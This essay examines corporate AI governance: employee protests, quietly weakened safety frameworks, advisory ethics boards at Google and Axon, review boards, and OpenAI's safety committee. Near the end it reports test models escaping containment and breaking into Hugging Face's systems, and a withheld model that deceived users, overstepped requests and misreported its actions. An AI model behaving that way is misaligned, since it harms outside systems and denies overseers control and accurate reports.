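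Google's employees had helped to end its work on Project Maven in 2018, and some of them tried again with an open letter. Close to 600 had signed it before the deal, and about 1,000 had by early May. Google told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened workers' bargaining power. The former employee also said that organising had become harder because Google had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network.

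Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, left after spending two months trying to prevent the Pentagon deal. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner recounts that the laboratory's head, Demis Hassabis, insisted after the deal that Google's AI principles "haven't changed". Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had worked on routing power through electrical grids, stopped work the day after the deal became public. She used sick leave and holiday until she resigned in October. Both made some personal sacrifice to act on their principles, but they did not change Google's decision.

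Public pressure had more effect on OpenAI, which signed its own Pentagon deal earlier in the year. Customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Concern for its reputation can therefore lead a company to reconsider a contract it has already signed. However, one Google DeepMind researcher suspected that Google was benefiting from public fatigue after the OpenAI row.

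### Safety frameworks that change

Google's deletion was easy to spot because it removed a whole section. Smaller edits are harder to follow, particularly in safety frameworks, which describe how AI developers will test new models for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find them. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of these frameworks from twelve developers and traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions by seven of the companies.

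Zhu counted a change as material if it altered how a commitment could bind the company, for instance by turning "must" into "may" or by dropping a threshold. About 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. One Google DeepMind framework set a threshold for AI that accelerated research "substantially" and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The next version referred only to "historical rates", while the announcement described the thresholds as "sharpened".

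Companies provided some explanation for eight of the revisions, such as a list of changes or a blog post. These explanations omitted 30% of the material changes. For another 34%, they indicated only roughly which area had changed, not what had happened to the commitment. Companies failed to fully identify 70% of weakened commitments, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. Zhu does not infer that they intended to hide anything, since the people who write these explanations may just be more interested in what they have added.

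The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments that the same revisions added. With these included, slightly under half of all material changes were weakenings. Zhu coded the changes with help from AI models and without a second human coder, and other models often produced different labels for whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part. The direction of the findings held up better than the exact percentages.

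A company can also weaken its published commitments while its practice stays the same or even improves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that a company might simplify its public commitments while tightening its internal procedures, or might have learned that the original commitments were badly judged. Outsiders can't easily tell which has happened. The difference may not matter much to someone relying on a commitment, because if the company can rewrite it whenever it becomes inconvenient, it is only a statement of what the company expects to do.

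### A limit that Anthropic kept

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, removed its commitments to pause development even if competitors carried on when it released the third version of its safety framework. It explained at length why, but Zhu found that the explanation did not fully identify 58 of the revision's 86 material changes.

In the same year, Anthropic held to a different limit under much greater pressure, refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. After months of negotiations failed, the Pentagon designated the company a national security supply chain risk in March 2026, which shut it out of military contracts. Anthropic says this has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The figure is the company's own,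 and it was suing at the time, but the loss was clearly large enough to make compliance tempting. OpenAI, xAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia all accepted similar terms.

Courts have disagreed about whether the government may designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). In September an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under another law, finding it reasonable for the Pentagon to worry that a restricted model might shut down during an operation. Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider.

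Anthropic kept its limit even though the penalty for breaking it (F in the inequality) was zero and the government's response raised the cost of keeping it (c) far above the value of a single contract. The company may have acted on conscience, or it may have expected its reputation for caution to be worth more in the long run. The case shows that a company can keep an expensive promise without enforcement. But nobody outside the company could have held it to the limit if its executives had decided to sign.

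## Corporate ethics boards that can only advise

Some companies have set up AI ethics boards, on which outsiders consider whether products and contracts fit the company's principles. These boards vary in who appoints the members, who pays them, how they vote and what they can do when the company disagrees.

### From consultation to veto

Suppose the camera company's board of outside professors has five members. The company could have given them any of these powers, listed from weakest to strongest:

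| Power | What the board could do about the station system | How the company could still ship |
|---|---|---|
| To be consulted | Give an opinion before the company decides | Ignore the opinion |
| To see documents | Read the error rates and the draft contract first | Ignore a better-informed opinion |
| To publish | Tell passengers and the press what it advised | Put up with the publicity |
| To delay | Hold the release for 90 days while it investigates | Wait |
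| To veto | Stop the release | Only by changing the board's rules or members |

A board may have a stronger power without having the weaker ones. It might be free to publish but have seen only what the company chose to show it, which would make its criticism easy to dismiss. A power's effect also depends on the circumstances. A 90-day delay would be a nuisance for a product with no deadline, but the station system is due in six weeks, so the same delay could lose the contract and would work almost like a veto.

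A board's power also depends on its membership, funding and voting rules. Employees on an internal board know whom to ask for data such as error rates, but management can dismiss them or close the board. Outsiders are more independent but mostly rely on what the company tells them, and the company can put unfavorable figures deep in a long report, where they are easy to miss. A company that funds its board year by year can threaten to withdraw the money, which is harder if it has already put several years' funding into a trust. If four of a board's five members must agree before it can object, any two can block an objection.

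A company can also promise to obey its ethics board. If the promise is an ordinary contract, a company that breaks it usually has to pay compensation but can go ahead with the release. A right under company law, such as one attached to a special class of shares, is usually enforceable. Few companies want to give up that much control, although Meta's Oversight Board can bind the company on individual posts and OpenAI's safety committee can hold back a release.

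Sometimes outsiders can't tell which powers a board has. When Google bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, the press reported that DeepMind's founders had made an ethics board a condition of the sale. Neither company published a list of the board's members or an account of its work. DeepMind was more open in 2016, when it appointed nine unpaid reviewers for its health care business. They could question staff, inspect documents and publish their findings, and they produced two annual reports. The right to publish did not protect the panel, which ended after Google took over the health business.

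### Google's nine-day council

Google announced another board, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC), on 26 March 2019. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) named eight members, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the former US deputy secretary of state William Burns. The council was to meet four times that year to discuss difficult subjects such as face recognition, and Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions.

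ATEAC's members would have had little power. *How Can We Know if You are Serious* (Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade, 2025) notes that they were unpaid volunteers whose recommendations Google's research and development teams were free to ignore. According to 9to5Google (2019), Google already had a council of senior executives and a group of senior experts to "handle the most complex and difficult issues". ATEAC was added to that system and had no authority over it.

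The public quarrel was mostly about who sat on Google's council. Google employees objected to Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, because of past comments they described as anti-trans and anti-immigrant. Some critics also objected to Dyan Gibbens, the head of a drone company. MIT Technology Review (2019) reported that almost a thousand people inside and outside Google had signed a protest letter by 1 April. *Real or artificial* (O’Brien and Lerman, 2019) later put the number of Google employees who had signed at more than 2,400. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, withdrew from the council, saying it was not the right forum for him. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it.

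The council would have met four times a year and given advice that Google could ignore, even if Google had replaced James with someone every employee admired. Liz O'Sullivan, who had left another AI company over its work on Project Maven, told O'Brien and Lerman that large companies that set up oversight with no authority to restrain them seem to be "doing it for the press of it all". Bryson disagreed, saying that she didn't think Google was "that stupid" and that companies worried about liability had a real interest in showing they had tried to build products properly.

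The complaints about ATEAC's membership and its lack of power are connected. Membership matters more when a board has more power, because a member whose views the staff find offensive can do more with a veto than with advice. The dispute over membership ended the council before it ever met, so we don't know whether Google would have listened to it. The staff petition changed Google's plans within days, although it had no formal standing.

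### Axon and the Taser drone

Axon, which makes Taser electric shock weapons and police body cameras, had an ethics board that lasted long enough to provide better evidence. Its members included academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. They signed non-disclosure agreements, and Axon then paid them modest fees and showed them products in development.

In 2021 Axon told the board about ION, a Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot and fire remotely. The members spent more than a year on the proposal and considered only a pilot in which the drone might replace a gun when an armed person made it dangerous for an officer to come within Taser range. They drafted safeguards, including a lock that would prevent firing without a supervisor's approval and a requirement that a legislature authorise any police force's use of the drone.

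In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against the pilot, even with every safeguard in place. Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues (2023) set out both sides' reasoning in *Axon's Project ION*. The minority thought the drones could substantially reduce the number of people American police shoot dead, then more than a thousand a year. The majority took that benefit seriously but doubted that police would keep to the safeguards. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies of very uneven quality, officers almost never pay damages themselves, and many who are fired by one agency find work at another.

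On 24 May a gunman killed 21 children and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, wrote that the company was "officially beginning development" of a drone system to stop such shootings (Fortune, 2022). Schools might keep the drones behind covers in the ceiling, and a remote operator would use the school's cameras to find the attacker. Axon's ethics board had never evaluated this use. Axon told the members shortly before the announcement, and Barry Friedman, the law professor who had chaired the board, said he "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting it.

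Nine members resigned on 6 June. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they acknowledged that they had joined knowing they were "advisory only" and that Axon had rejected their advice before, but said that this time it had bypassed its commitment to consult them. Being consulted is the weakest power a board can have, and Axon broke that commitment when the board's advice was most inconvenient. Smith defended the announcement in an interview, saying the idea belonged in the public conversation about school safety, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022).

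Published accounts disagree on the size of the board. *Axon Ethics Board members resign after company announces plans* (Henriquez, 2022) gives it 13 members, and others give it 11. The most reliable figure is 12, because it comes from the former members and matches the 8–4 vote against the pilot. If all 12 voted, at least one of the nine who resigned had supported testing an armed drone but was unwilling to stay after Axon announced a different one without asking the board. The resignations therefore can't have been only a protest by the majority whose vote Axon had disregarded.

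Axon then paused the project. Police Magazine reported that Smith called the school drone "an idea, not a product" and said it was a long way off.

### What Axon did next

In September 2022 Axon replaced the board with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders. According to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), an Axon executive vice president leads the new council, which advises on "a limited number of products per year". When the article came out, the old board's reports had disappeared from Axon's website, and the new council had published none there. Axon's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) still lists the council as an advisory board that gives the company's directors "insight". The council also helps Axon develop product review processes, which could influence a design early on, but the report mentions no power to stop a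 product.

Axon remained interested in armed drones after the pause. In April 2023 it wrote that it saw opportunities to put "less-lethal" equipment on robots, and that July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. It told The Markup that September that it was still exploring the Taser drone but had none for sale. In 2026 it invested in The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes AI systems for military drones, according to the Kyiv Post's *Ukraine’s The Fourth Law Secures Investment From Axon to Scale Drone AI*. That November it announced a $1.2 billion investment in Skydio, whose drones police send to emergencies (SecurityInfoWatch's *Axon to Invest $1.2B in Skydio, Gain Exclusive Public Safety Distribution Rights* (2026)). Neither investment is for a Taser drone, and the money for Ukraine is meant to help defend cities against attack drones, so they don't show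 that Axon has revived the school plan.

Axon has more clearly gone back on its 2019 decision, made on the board's advice, not to put face recognition on its body cameras. In December 2025 it began a trial of cameras with face recognition in Edmonton, Canada. Smith called the trial "early-stage field research", while Friedman complained of too little public debate and expert vetting, according to the Daily Herald.

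### Ethics staff who can't decide

Many companies also employ AI ethics staff. They usually know the products far better than an outside professor who visits four times a year, but their expertise doesn't give them the right to decide anything.

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, wrote a paper with several co-authors on the risks of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It discussed the energy the models use, the biases they absorb from their training text and the danger that readers will trust fluent writing with no understanding behind it. Google's managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru set conditions for doing so and said that if Google couldn't meet them, she would arrange a date to leave. In December Google told her it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. Gebru says Google fired her.

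Google said the paper had ignored relevant research, and objected to an email Gebru had sent colleagues criticising the company. More than 2,000 employees signed a letter supporting her. Two months later Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, saying she had broken its rules by moving confidential files out of the company.

People still dispute whether Gebru resigned and whether Google's criticism of the paper was fair. Either way, she had no authority to stop Google from releasing a language model, while its managers could stop her from publishing a paper under the company's name. The paper still came out in 2021, and the dispute brought it many more readers.

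Interviews with people in similar jobs suggest that the difficulty is common. Ali, Christin, Smart and Katila interviewed 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), mostly technology workers responsible for bringing ethics into product development. The interviewees struggled to get attention for ethics in companies organised around product launches. Their managers rewarded progress on numerical targets, and ethical improvements are hard to count. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on to persuade product teams. As a result, raising a problem was often personally risky, especially for workers from marginalised groups.

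*Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), by Rakova, Yang, Cramer and Chowdhury, had reported some of the same problems, based on interviews with 26 practitioners at 19 organisations. Many described companies that acted on ethical problems only after outside pressure, such as bad press, and left it unclear who was accountable. Both samples are small, and frustrated people may be more willing to talk, so the interviews don't show how often ethics staff lose an argument. They are better evidence of how it happens. At the camera company, a member of the ethics staff would have to persuade a manager whose bonus depends on shipping in six weeks, and might find in the fourth week that a reorganisation had given the project to someone else.

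Companies can also cut their ethics staff and continue releasing products, as Twitter and Microsoft did. Twitter dismissed most of its ethical AI team in November 2022. Microsoft closed its ethics and society team in early 2023, during wider layoffs, though it kept a separate Office of Responsible AI.

### Would better people have helped?

Biddle and his co-authors at the Georgia Institute of Technology treat such closures as a sign that the boards lacked power. They argue that ATEAC lacked it because of its place in the organisation, "not because of any personal characteristics of the individuals within the office". If the camera company replaced its five professors with braver ones, the head of product would receive a more strongly worded memo but could still ignore it.

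They take their account of power from a 1971 theory of organisations. On this theory, a unit has power only if it meets three conditions:

1. It helps the organisation cope with uncertainty, such as how regulators or the public will react to a product.
2. The organisation can't easily replace it.
3. It is central, meaning that its work connects with that of other units and that closing it would quickly disrupt the main business.

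Biddle and colleagues argue that an ethics office has some power if it meets all three conditions and is merely symbolic if it fails any of them. So a company can't create a powerful office simply by hiring good people. Someone has to make the company need the office. If the police force refused to buy any system that the five professors hadn't approved, for example, the camera company would lose sales by closing the board. Biddle and colleagues name three possible sources of such pressure: customers and the public, governments, and people the company can't do without, such as major investors.

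The argument explains ATEAC well, but it separates symbolic offices from powerful ones too sharply. An office without power might still do some good, for instance if its posters prompted a researcher to think about a risk. Biddle and colleagues accept this but still call such an office merely performative, which seems inconsistent with their own definition of a symbolic office as one that doesn't actually promote ethical values. Axon's board is a harder case than the posters. For years it influenced what Axon sold, but it was hardly central, since Axon carried on selling after losing it. Biddle and colleagues could reply that power comes in degrees and that Axon's board had a little. But then we could know that an office has some power and still know very little about whether it can stop anything.

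The structural argument is more convincing as a claim about reliability. Smith ran Axon when it took the board's advice in 2019 and when it bypassed the board in 2022, and Friedman has said nothing to suggest that the board's members became less capable in between. The advice worked when the chief executive was willing to take it. Individuals therefore mattered a great deal, but the important one was the chief executive, whom the board could not overrule.

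Biddle and colleagues also suggest that journalists, auditors and regulators ask whether projects need the office's approval, whether the office can refuse it, and whether it has ever done so. The last question is especially useful because a company can easily write into a charter a right of refusal that nobody expects to use.

### Advice that companies took

Microsoft offers the best-known evidence that advice can work. Its Aether committee (AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research) advises the company's leaders and has working groups on subjects such as fairness and safety. In 2018 Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft researcher who helped set it up, said the company had cut off significant sales because of the committee's advice and, in other contracts, had limited what the customer could do, for example by ruling out face recognition.

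Horvitz didn't name the customers or say how much the sales were worth, so nobody outside Microsoft can check the claim. But it is plausible. The next year Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had refused to supply face recognition for a California police force's cars and body cameras, because errors would lead officers to stop women and members of minorities too often. The camera company's engineer might raise a similar objection. It is not clear how much Aether contributed to Microsoft's refusal.

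Microsoft could also afford to lose the sale. Its revenue in 2018 was about $110 billion, so a sale that mattered to one team could make almost no difference to the company. A small company that depends on the station contract would lose much more by following the same advice. Aether is evidence that a committee without a veto can stop a sale when the executives agree with it, but we don't know what happened when they disagreed.

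Former members of Axon's ethics board credit their advice not only for the company's 2019 decision on face recognition, but also for persuading it to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media and to support legislation on licence plate readers. In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* (Smith, 2025), the chief executive presents the 2019 decision as the company's own and attributes it to concerns over bias, accuracy and oversight. The two accounts are compatible, since good advice often gives an executive reasons that he comes to regard as his own.

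The decision on face recognition kept the software off Axon's cameras for about six years, a substantial result for a board that had no formal power to delay anything. The delay may have prevented some police forces from misusing the software, and it allowed time for its accuracy to improve before officers wore it on patrol. But the board no longer existed when Axon reconsidered, so its former chair had to object through the press.

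### Resignation as a weak veto

The 2022 pause is harder to interpret because it followed a public row, after the board's advice had already failed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, described the plan as "(for now) thwarted" and thanked both the people who had complained on social media and the board members who had resigned (EFF, 2022). One of those members worked for the foundation, so it wasn't a neutral observer. Nobody can separate the effect of the resignations from that of the wider criticism, but Axon linked the pause to the resignations, according to Friedman and colleagues.

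Resignation can act as a weak veto because it makes a private disagreement public. In the earlier illustration, the station contract was worth $2 million in profit, and the company expected bad publicity to cost it $0.5 million. Suppose all five professors resign and the expected cost of publicity doubles to $1 million. A company that cares only about money still won't give up the contract. But it will postpone the system for a year if the delay costs $0.8 million and it expects the publicity to have faded by then. Publicity can therefore be enough to delay a project but not to cancel it. This fits what happened at Axon, where pausing also cost little because the product was years away.

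An executive who expects a board's members to resign together may compromise to avoid it, but once they have resigned, they can't use the same threat over the next product. An Axon executive led the company's next council. A foundation that held Axon shares complained that Smith had still not committed to heeding the council's advice, and asked the other shareholders to vote to end work on the Taser drone. Axon's management opposed the proposal.

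Members also need to be free to explain why they left. Axon's non-disclosure agreements covered products the company had not made public. Friedman and his co-authors could write about the drone because Axon had already disclosed it in press releases, patents and statements by its executives. If Axon had ignored the vote and developed the drone in secret, the members could still have resigned, but they couldn't have told the public why. A right to publish would make the threat of resignation much stronger and would let members speak without giving up their seats.

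The row doesn't seem to have done lasting harm to Axon's business. Its revenue rose from about $1.2 billion in 2022 to $2.8 billion in 2025. It might have grown faster without the controversy, but those figures give executives at other companies little reason to fear a similar dispute. Ryan Calo, a law professor who was one of the nine, told The Markup that ethics is good but "law needs to be a backstop".

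A veto would have protected the board's decision for longer, but it would also have let eight members block a pilot that four of their colleagues thought might save lives. It would have bound only Axon. The board had worried that an Axon drone would encourage competitors to sell armed drones with fewer safeguards, but competitors didn't need Axon to go first. In July 2026, CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* reported that another company's drones would be in schools in three states that academic year.

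## Boards that can say no: how a veto works and fails

Suppose the camera company's rules forbid it to launch the station system until its five outside professors approve. The head of product still wants to ship in six weeks, and he has several ways round this veto. He can call the launch a "pilot" and argue that the rule covers only finished products. He can send the professors the laboratory error rates but not the results of tests in poor light. He can ask the chief executive to use a clause for urgent cases, or send 40 other releases for review in the same week. If all that fails, he can wait until two of the professors' terms run out and suggest friendlier replacements.

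None of these moves abolishes the veto, but any of them can defeat it. A working veto therefore needs five things:

1. The board hears of a decision before it takes effect, and the project team doesn't choose which decisions count.
2. The board gets the facts, including those that make the project look bad.
3. Nobody else in the organisation can override a refusal.
4. The board has enough staff and time to check what the project team tells it.
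5. The company can't remove the members, or cut off their money, because it dislikes a decision.

The time a board needs is easy to underestimate. If five professors can each spare 10 hours a month, the board has 50 hours. That allows 25 hours per release when there are two a month, enough to read the test reports and question the engineers. If there are 40, the board has an hour and a quarter for each and will probably rely on the project team's summary.

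A veto's strength also depends on what happens when the board doesn't act. If a release needs the board's approval, it waits until the board approves it, but if the board only has a right to object, the release goes ahead unless the board objects in time. Suppose a board of four decides by majority and splits two against two over the station system. The system stays switched off under the approval rule, while under the objection rule the cameras start matching faces. A project team that sends documents late delays its own launch if it needs approval, but benefits under the objection rule because the board has less time to object.

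### Committees that approve research on people

Universities and hospitals have used the approval rule for decades. The National Research Act, which Congress passed after the Tuskegee study, required institutions to set up committees, known in the United States as institutional review boards, to review research on human beings. Under the federal rules, a board can approve a study, require changes to it, refuse it, or suspend it once it is under way. A university's officials can stop a study the board has approved, but they can't approve one it has refused.

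The rules cover some of the other conditions. A committee needs at least five members, including one who isn't a scientist and one with no other connection to the institution. A member with a conflict of interest can't take part in the review, and the institution has to provide enough staff. Protection from removal is weaker, since the institution appoints the members and may want the grant money that comes with the studies they review.

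In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending and programmes for Congress, tested how carefully these committees check facts. Its investigators invented a medical device company and a gel for surgeons to leave inside a patient's abdomen, then submitted a study of the gel to three commercial committees. Two refused it. The third, Coast IRB, had full legal power to refuse but approved the study without discovering that the company did not exist, and closed soon after the deception became public. Commercial committees earn fees from the companies whose studies they review, which gives them a reason to be easy to deal with.

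A committee can also lose its say because the decision is made elsewhere. In January 2012 Facebook changed the mix of positive and negative posts that 689,003 users saw, to find out whether this would alter the emotions in their own posts. Researchers at Cornell University worked on the study. Facebook had no such committee, and Cornell's concluded that it did not need to review the experiment because Facebook had run it for internal purposes.

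Under the federal rules, committees are also not supposed to count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's results, such as effects on public policy, among the risks of the research. This limit is important for AI. A university team developing face matching would have to protect the volunteers who sat for photographs, but its committee wouldn't weigh what a police force might later do with the software.

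### Stanford's hold on grant money

A group at Stanford University designed the Ethics and Society Review to cover those wider risks. It worked with a large AI grant programme there. Applicants wrote a statement describing how their project might harm society or particular groups, and what they would do about it. A panel of faculty from different disciplines read the statement and could ask for changes. The researchers didn't receive the money until they had completed the review.

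Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who ran the programme, evaluated its first year in *Ethics and Society Review* (2021). The panel considered 41 proposals and eventually cleared them all. Its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people, possible misuse of the results and unrepresentative data. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% felt that the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. There were few replies, so the true proportion could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%. The survey measured researchers' opinions of the review, so it can't show whether their projects later did less harm.

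A board can have an effect without ever issuing a final refusal, if most applicants change their plans to get funding or write better ones because they expect questions. Counting refusals can make such a board look like a rubber stamp, so comparing the first draft of a proposal with the approved version would be more informative.

Stanford's panel controlled one source of money, so a researcher with other funds could have carried on without its approval. It also had an easier job than the camera company's professors would, because a few weeks' delay rarely ruins a research project but might lead the police to give the station contract to another supplier.

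### What OpenAI's safety committee may do

Among the large AI developers, OpenAI has published the clearest version of a veto over releases. Its Safety and Security Committee had much less power when it began in May 2024. OpenAI said then that the committee would first evaluate the company's safeguards over 90 days and make recommendations to the full board. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of the committee's leaders. He left it later that year, and in September 2024 the board gave the committee authority to oversee safety and security.

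The committee became more important when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business, which became a public benefit corporation (a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as profit). State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed California's and Delaware's not to object. The California Attorney General (2025) agreed terms with OpenAI in a memorandum, four paragraphs of which define the committee's position.

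Paragraph 8 requires the company's directors, on safety and security, to consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and to ignore shareholders' financial interests. Paragraph 9 makes the committee part of the nonprofit and gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, through a contract between the nonprofit and the company. Paragraph 10 keeps the committee's chair off the company's board but lets him attend all board meetings and gives him everything the directors regularly see, along with any further information they get about safety.

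Paragraph 11 contains the power closest to a veto. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model passes the company's own risk thresholds. A company that wrote lenient thresholds would therefore still have to satisfy the committee.

| What a veto needs | What the memorandum provides | What it leaves uncertain |
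|---|---|---|
| Notice | The chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees | Whether the committee hears of decisions that never reach the board |
| Facts | The chair gets the safety information that directors get | What staff leave out before it reaches the directors |
| No override | The committee can halt a release that meets the company's thresholds | Which actions need its approval beforehand |
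| Staff | The company must give the nonprofit reasonable resources free of charge | How much of this goes to the committee |
| Protection from removal | The attorney general gets advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority | Whether members can keep their seats after an unpopular decision |

If a release needs the committee's approval, its four busy members can delay it by not getting round to it, but if they only have the power to halt a release, they must act before the launch date. OpenAI hasn't published the contract that would show which actions need approval and which the committee can only halt. Normally, the company decides first. Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that an internal advisory group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough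 to release.

Protection from removal looks like the weakest of the five. OpenAI agreed that the committee "will continue to have" its power to halt releases, but the same paragraph allows material changes to the committee's authority with only advance notice. The memorandum sets no fixed terms for members, and most of the nonprofit's board, to which the committee belongs, also sit on the company's board. Still, unlike Axon's ethics board, the committee has an outsider with a legal interest in its survival. If OpenAI abolished the power to halt releases, the attorney general could take the dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

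### Two requests for delay

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. Soon after the restructuring, he said in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) that the committee could ask OpenAI to delay a model until the company had dealt with particular risks. He wouldn't say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential.

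Kolter was more forthcoming in May 2026, when he testified under oath in a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, one of its founders. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and AI policy advocates who consider the restructuring a loss for the public, quotes the transcript. Kolter said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for more information before its final review, which also caused delays, and that there had been no pushback.

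This sworn testimony is better evidence than anyone has produced for most corporate boards, and it shows that the committee's questions slowed OpenAI down. Based on it, Not For Private Gain, which is otherwise critical, listed the power to halt releases among the terms that OpenAI had kept.

But we don't know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what OpenAI changed as a result. Kolter's words could equally describe a three-day delay for a missing test report or a three-month delay for a serious danger. The absence of pushback could mean that OpenAI respects the committee, or that the committee has asked only for delays the company could easily accept. As with Microsoft's Aether committee, nobody outside the company has seen what happens when the committee tries to block something the chief executive wants.

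### Which criticisms still hold

One of the criticisms that Not For Private Gain published in September 2026 was soon out of date. At the time, Kolter was the only director on the nonprofit's board who was not also on the company's. The California memorandum requires at least one more within a year of the restructuring. In the same month as the criticisms, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. He led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) from 2017 to 2021 and later advised the US government on testing advanced models. He also joined the safety committee, and he can attend the company's board meetings but not vote.

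Christiano's appointment clearly satisfies Delaware's parallel terms. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the nonprofit needed two directors, including the committee's chair, who were not on the company's board. California's wording differs slightly in requiring a "current" director of the nonprofit, which a strict reader might take to mean someone already on the board in October 2025. But it would be odd for California to object to a new director who is more independent than the old ones.

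The overlap has shrunk but not disappeared. In late 2025 the committee had four members, and all but Kolter were also directors of the company. If those three are still on it, Christiano's arrival means that three of its five members sit on the company's board. Paragraph 8 reduces the legal conflict, since the company's directors must also put the mission first when they decide about safety, but it can't remove the commercial temptation. Ellen Aprill, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Not For Private Gain also points out that two directors who joined both boards in 2026 run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI.

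The complaint about staff still seems valid. The committee consists of part-time board members, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help it oversee the company, although it had hired people to make grants. Christiano's expertise can partly make up for this, but one expert can't read everything that thousands of employees produce. He also has a post at a US government centre that evaluates AI models, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

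Another criticism concerns harm that occurs before a release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had known about earlier failures to contain models or had a part in the decisions that led to the break-in. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation.

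A veto over releases would have come too late here, because OpenAI had not released anything. On paper, the committee's authority is wider and covers the development of models as well as their deployment. But while a launch is a single event that is easy to put before a committee, development involves hundreds of small decisions, such as whether to restart a test after a server crashes, and staff make most of them without asking a director. Unless somebody tells the committee which of these decisions are dangerous, its approval right over "safety and security" gives it little practical control over them.

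The committee therefore depends on employees who are willing to speak. In October 2026, a week after OpenAI dismissed them from its safety and alignment staff, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the committee in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They warned that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They denied leaking information to the press and said their work with outside researchers had followed the company's norms at the time. They have an obvious interest in how people see their dismissal, and they acknowledged that other versions of events were circulating. Balesni also says he had discussed his work with board members, which suggests that some information did reach directors. But if employees conclude that raising a concern could get them fired, the committee will learn less, even with its right to attend meetings.

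In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would begin assessing its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. These assessors could give the committee information about the company that doesn't depend on its managers. But they don't replace a staff of the committee's own, which could follow up a director's question the same day.

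Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that AI developers, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at roughly 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, while stressing that these were personal estimates. He asked the rest of the world to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. The committee has given outsiders little that they can verify.

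### Who withheld GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. It was too deceptive and went beyond what users had asked without checking back for instructions. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, adds that it failed to tell people about some things it had or hadn't done.

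The public evidence doesn't show that the committee used its veto here. Jain, who explained the decision, works for the company and spoke on its behalf. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, attributes the decision to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had voiced. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, calls it a "seemingly unilateral" decision by OpenAI. The company made the decision, but it isn't clear whether the committee asked for it, approved it or simply heard about it.

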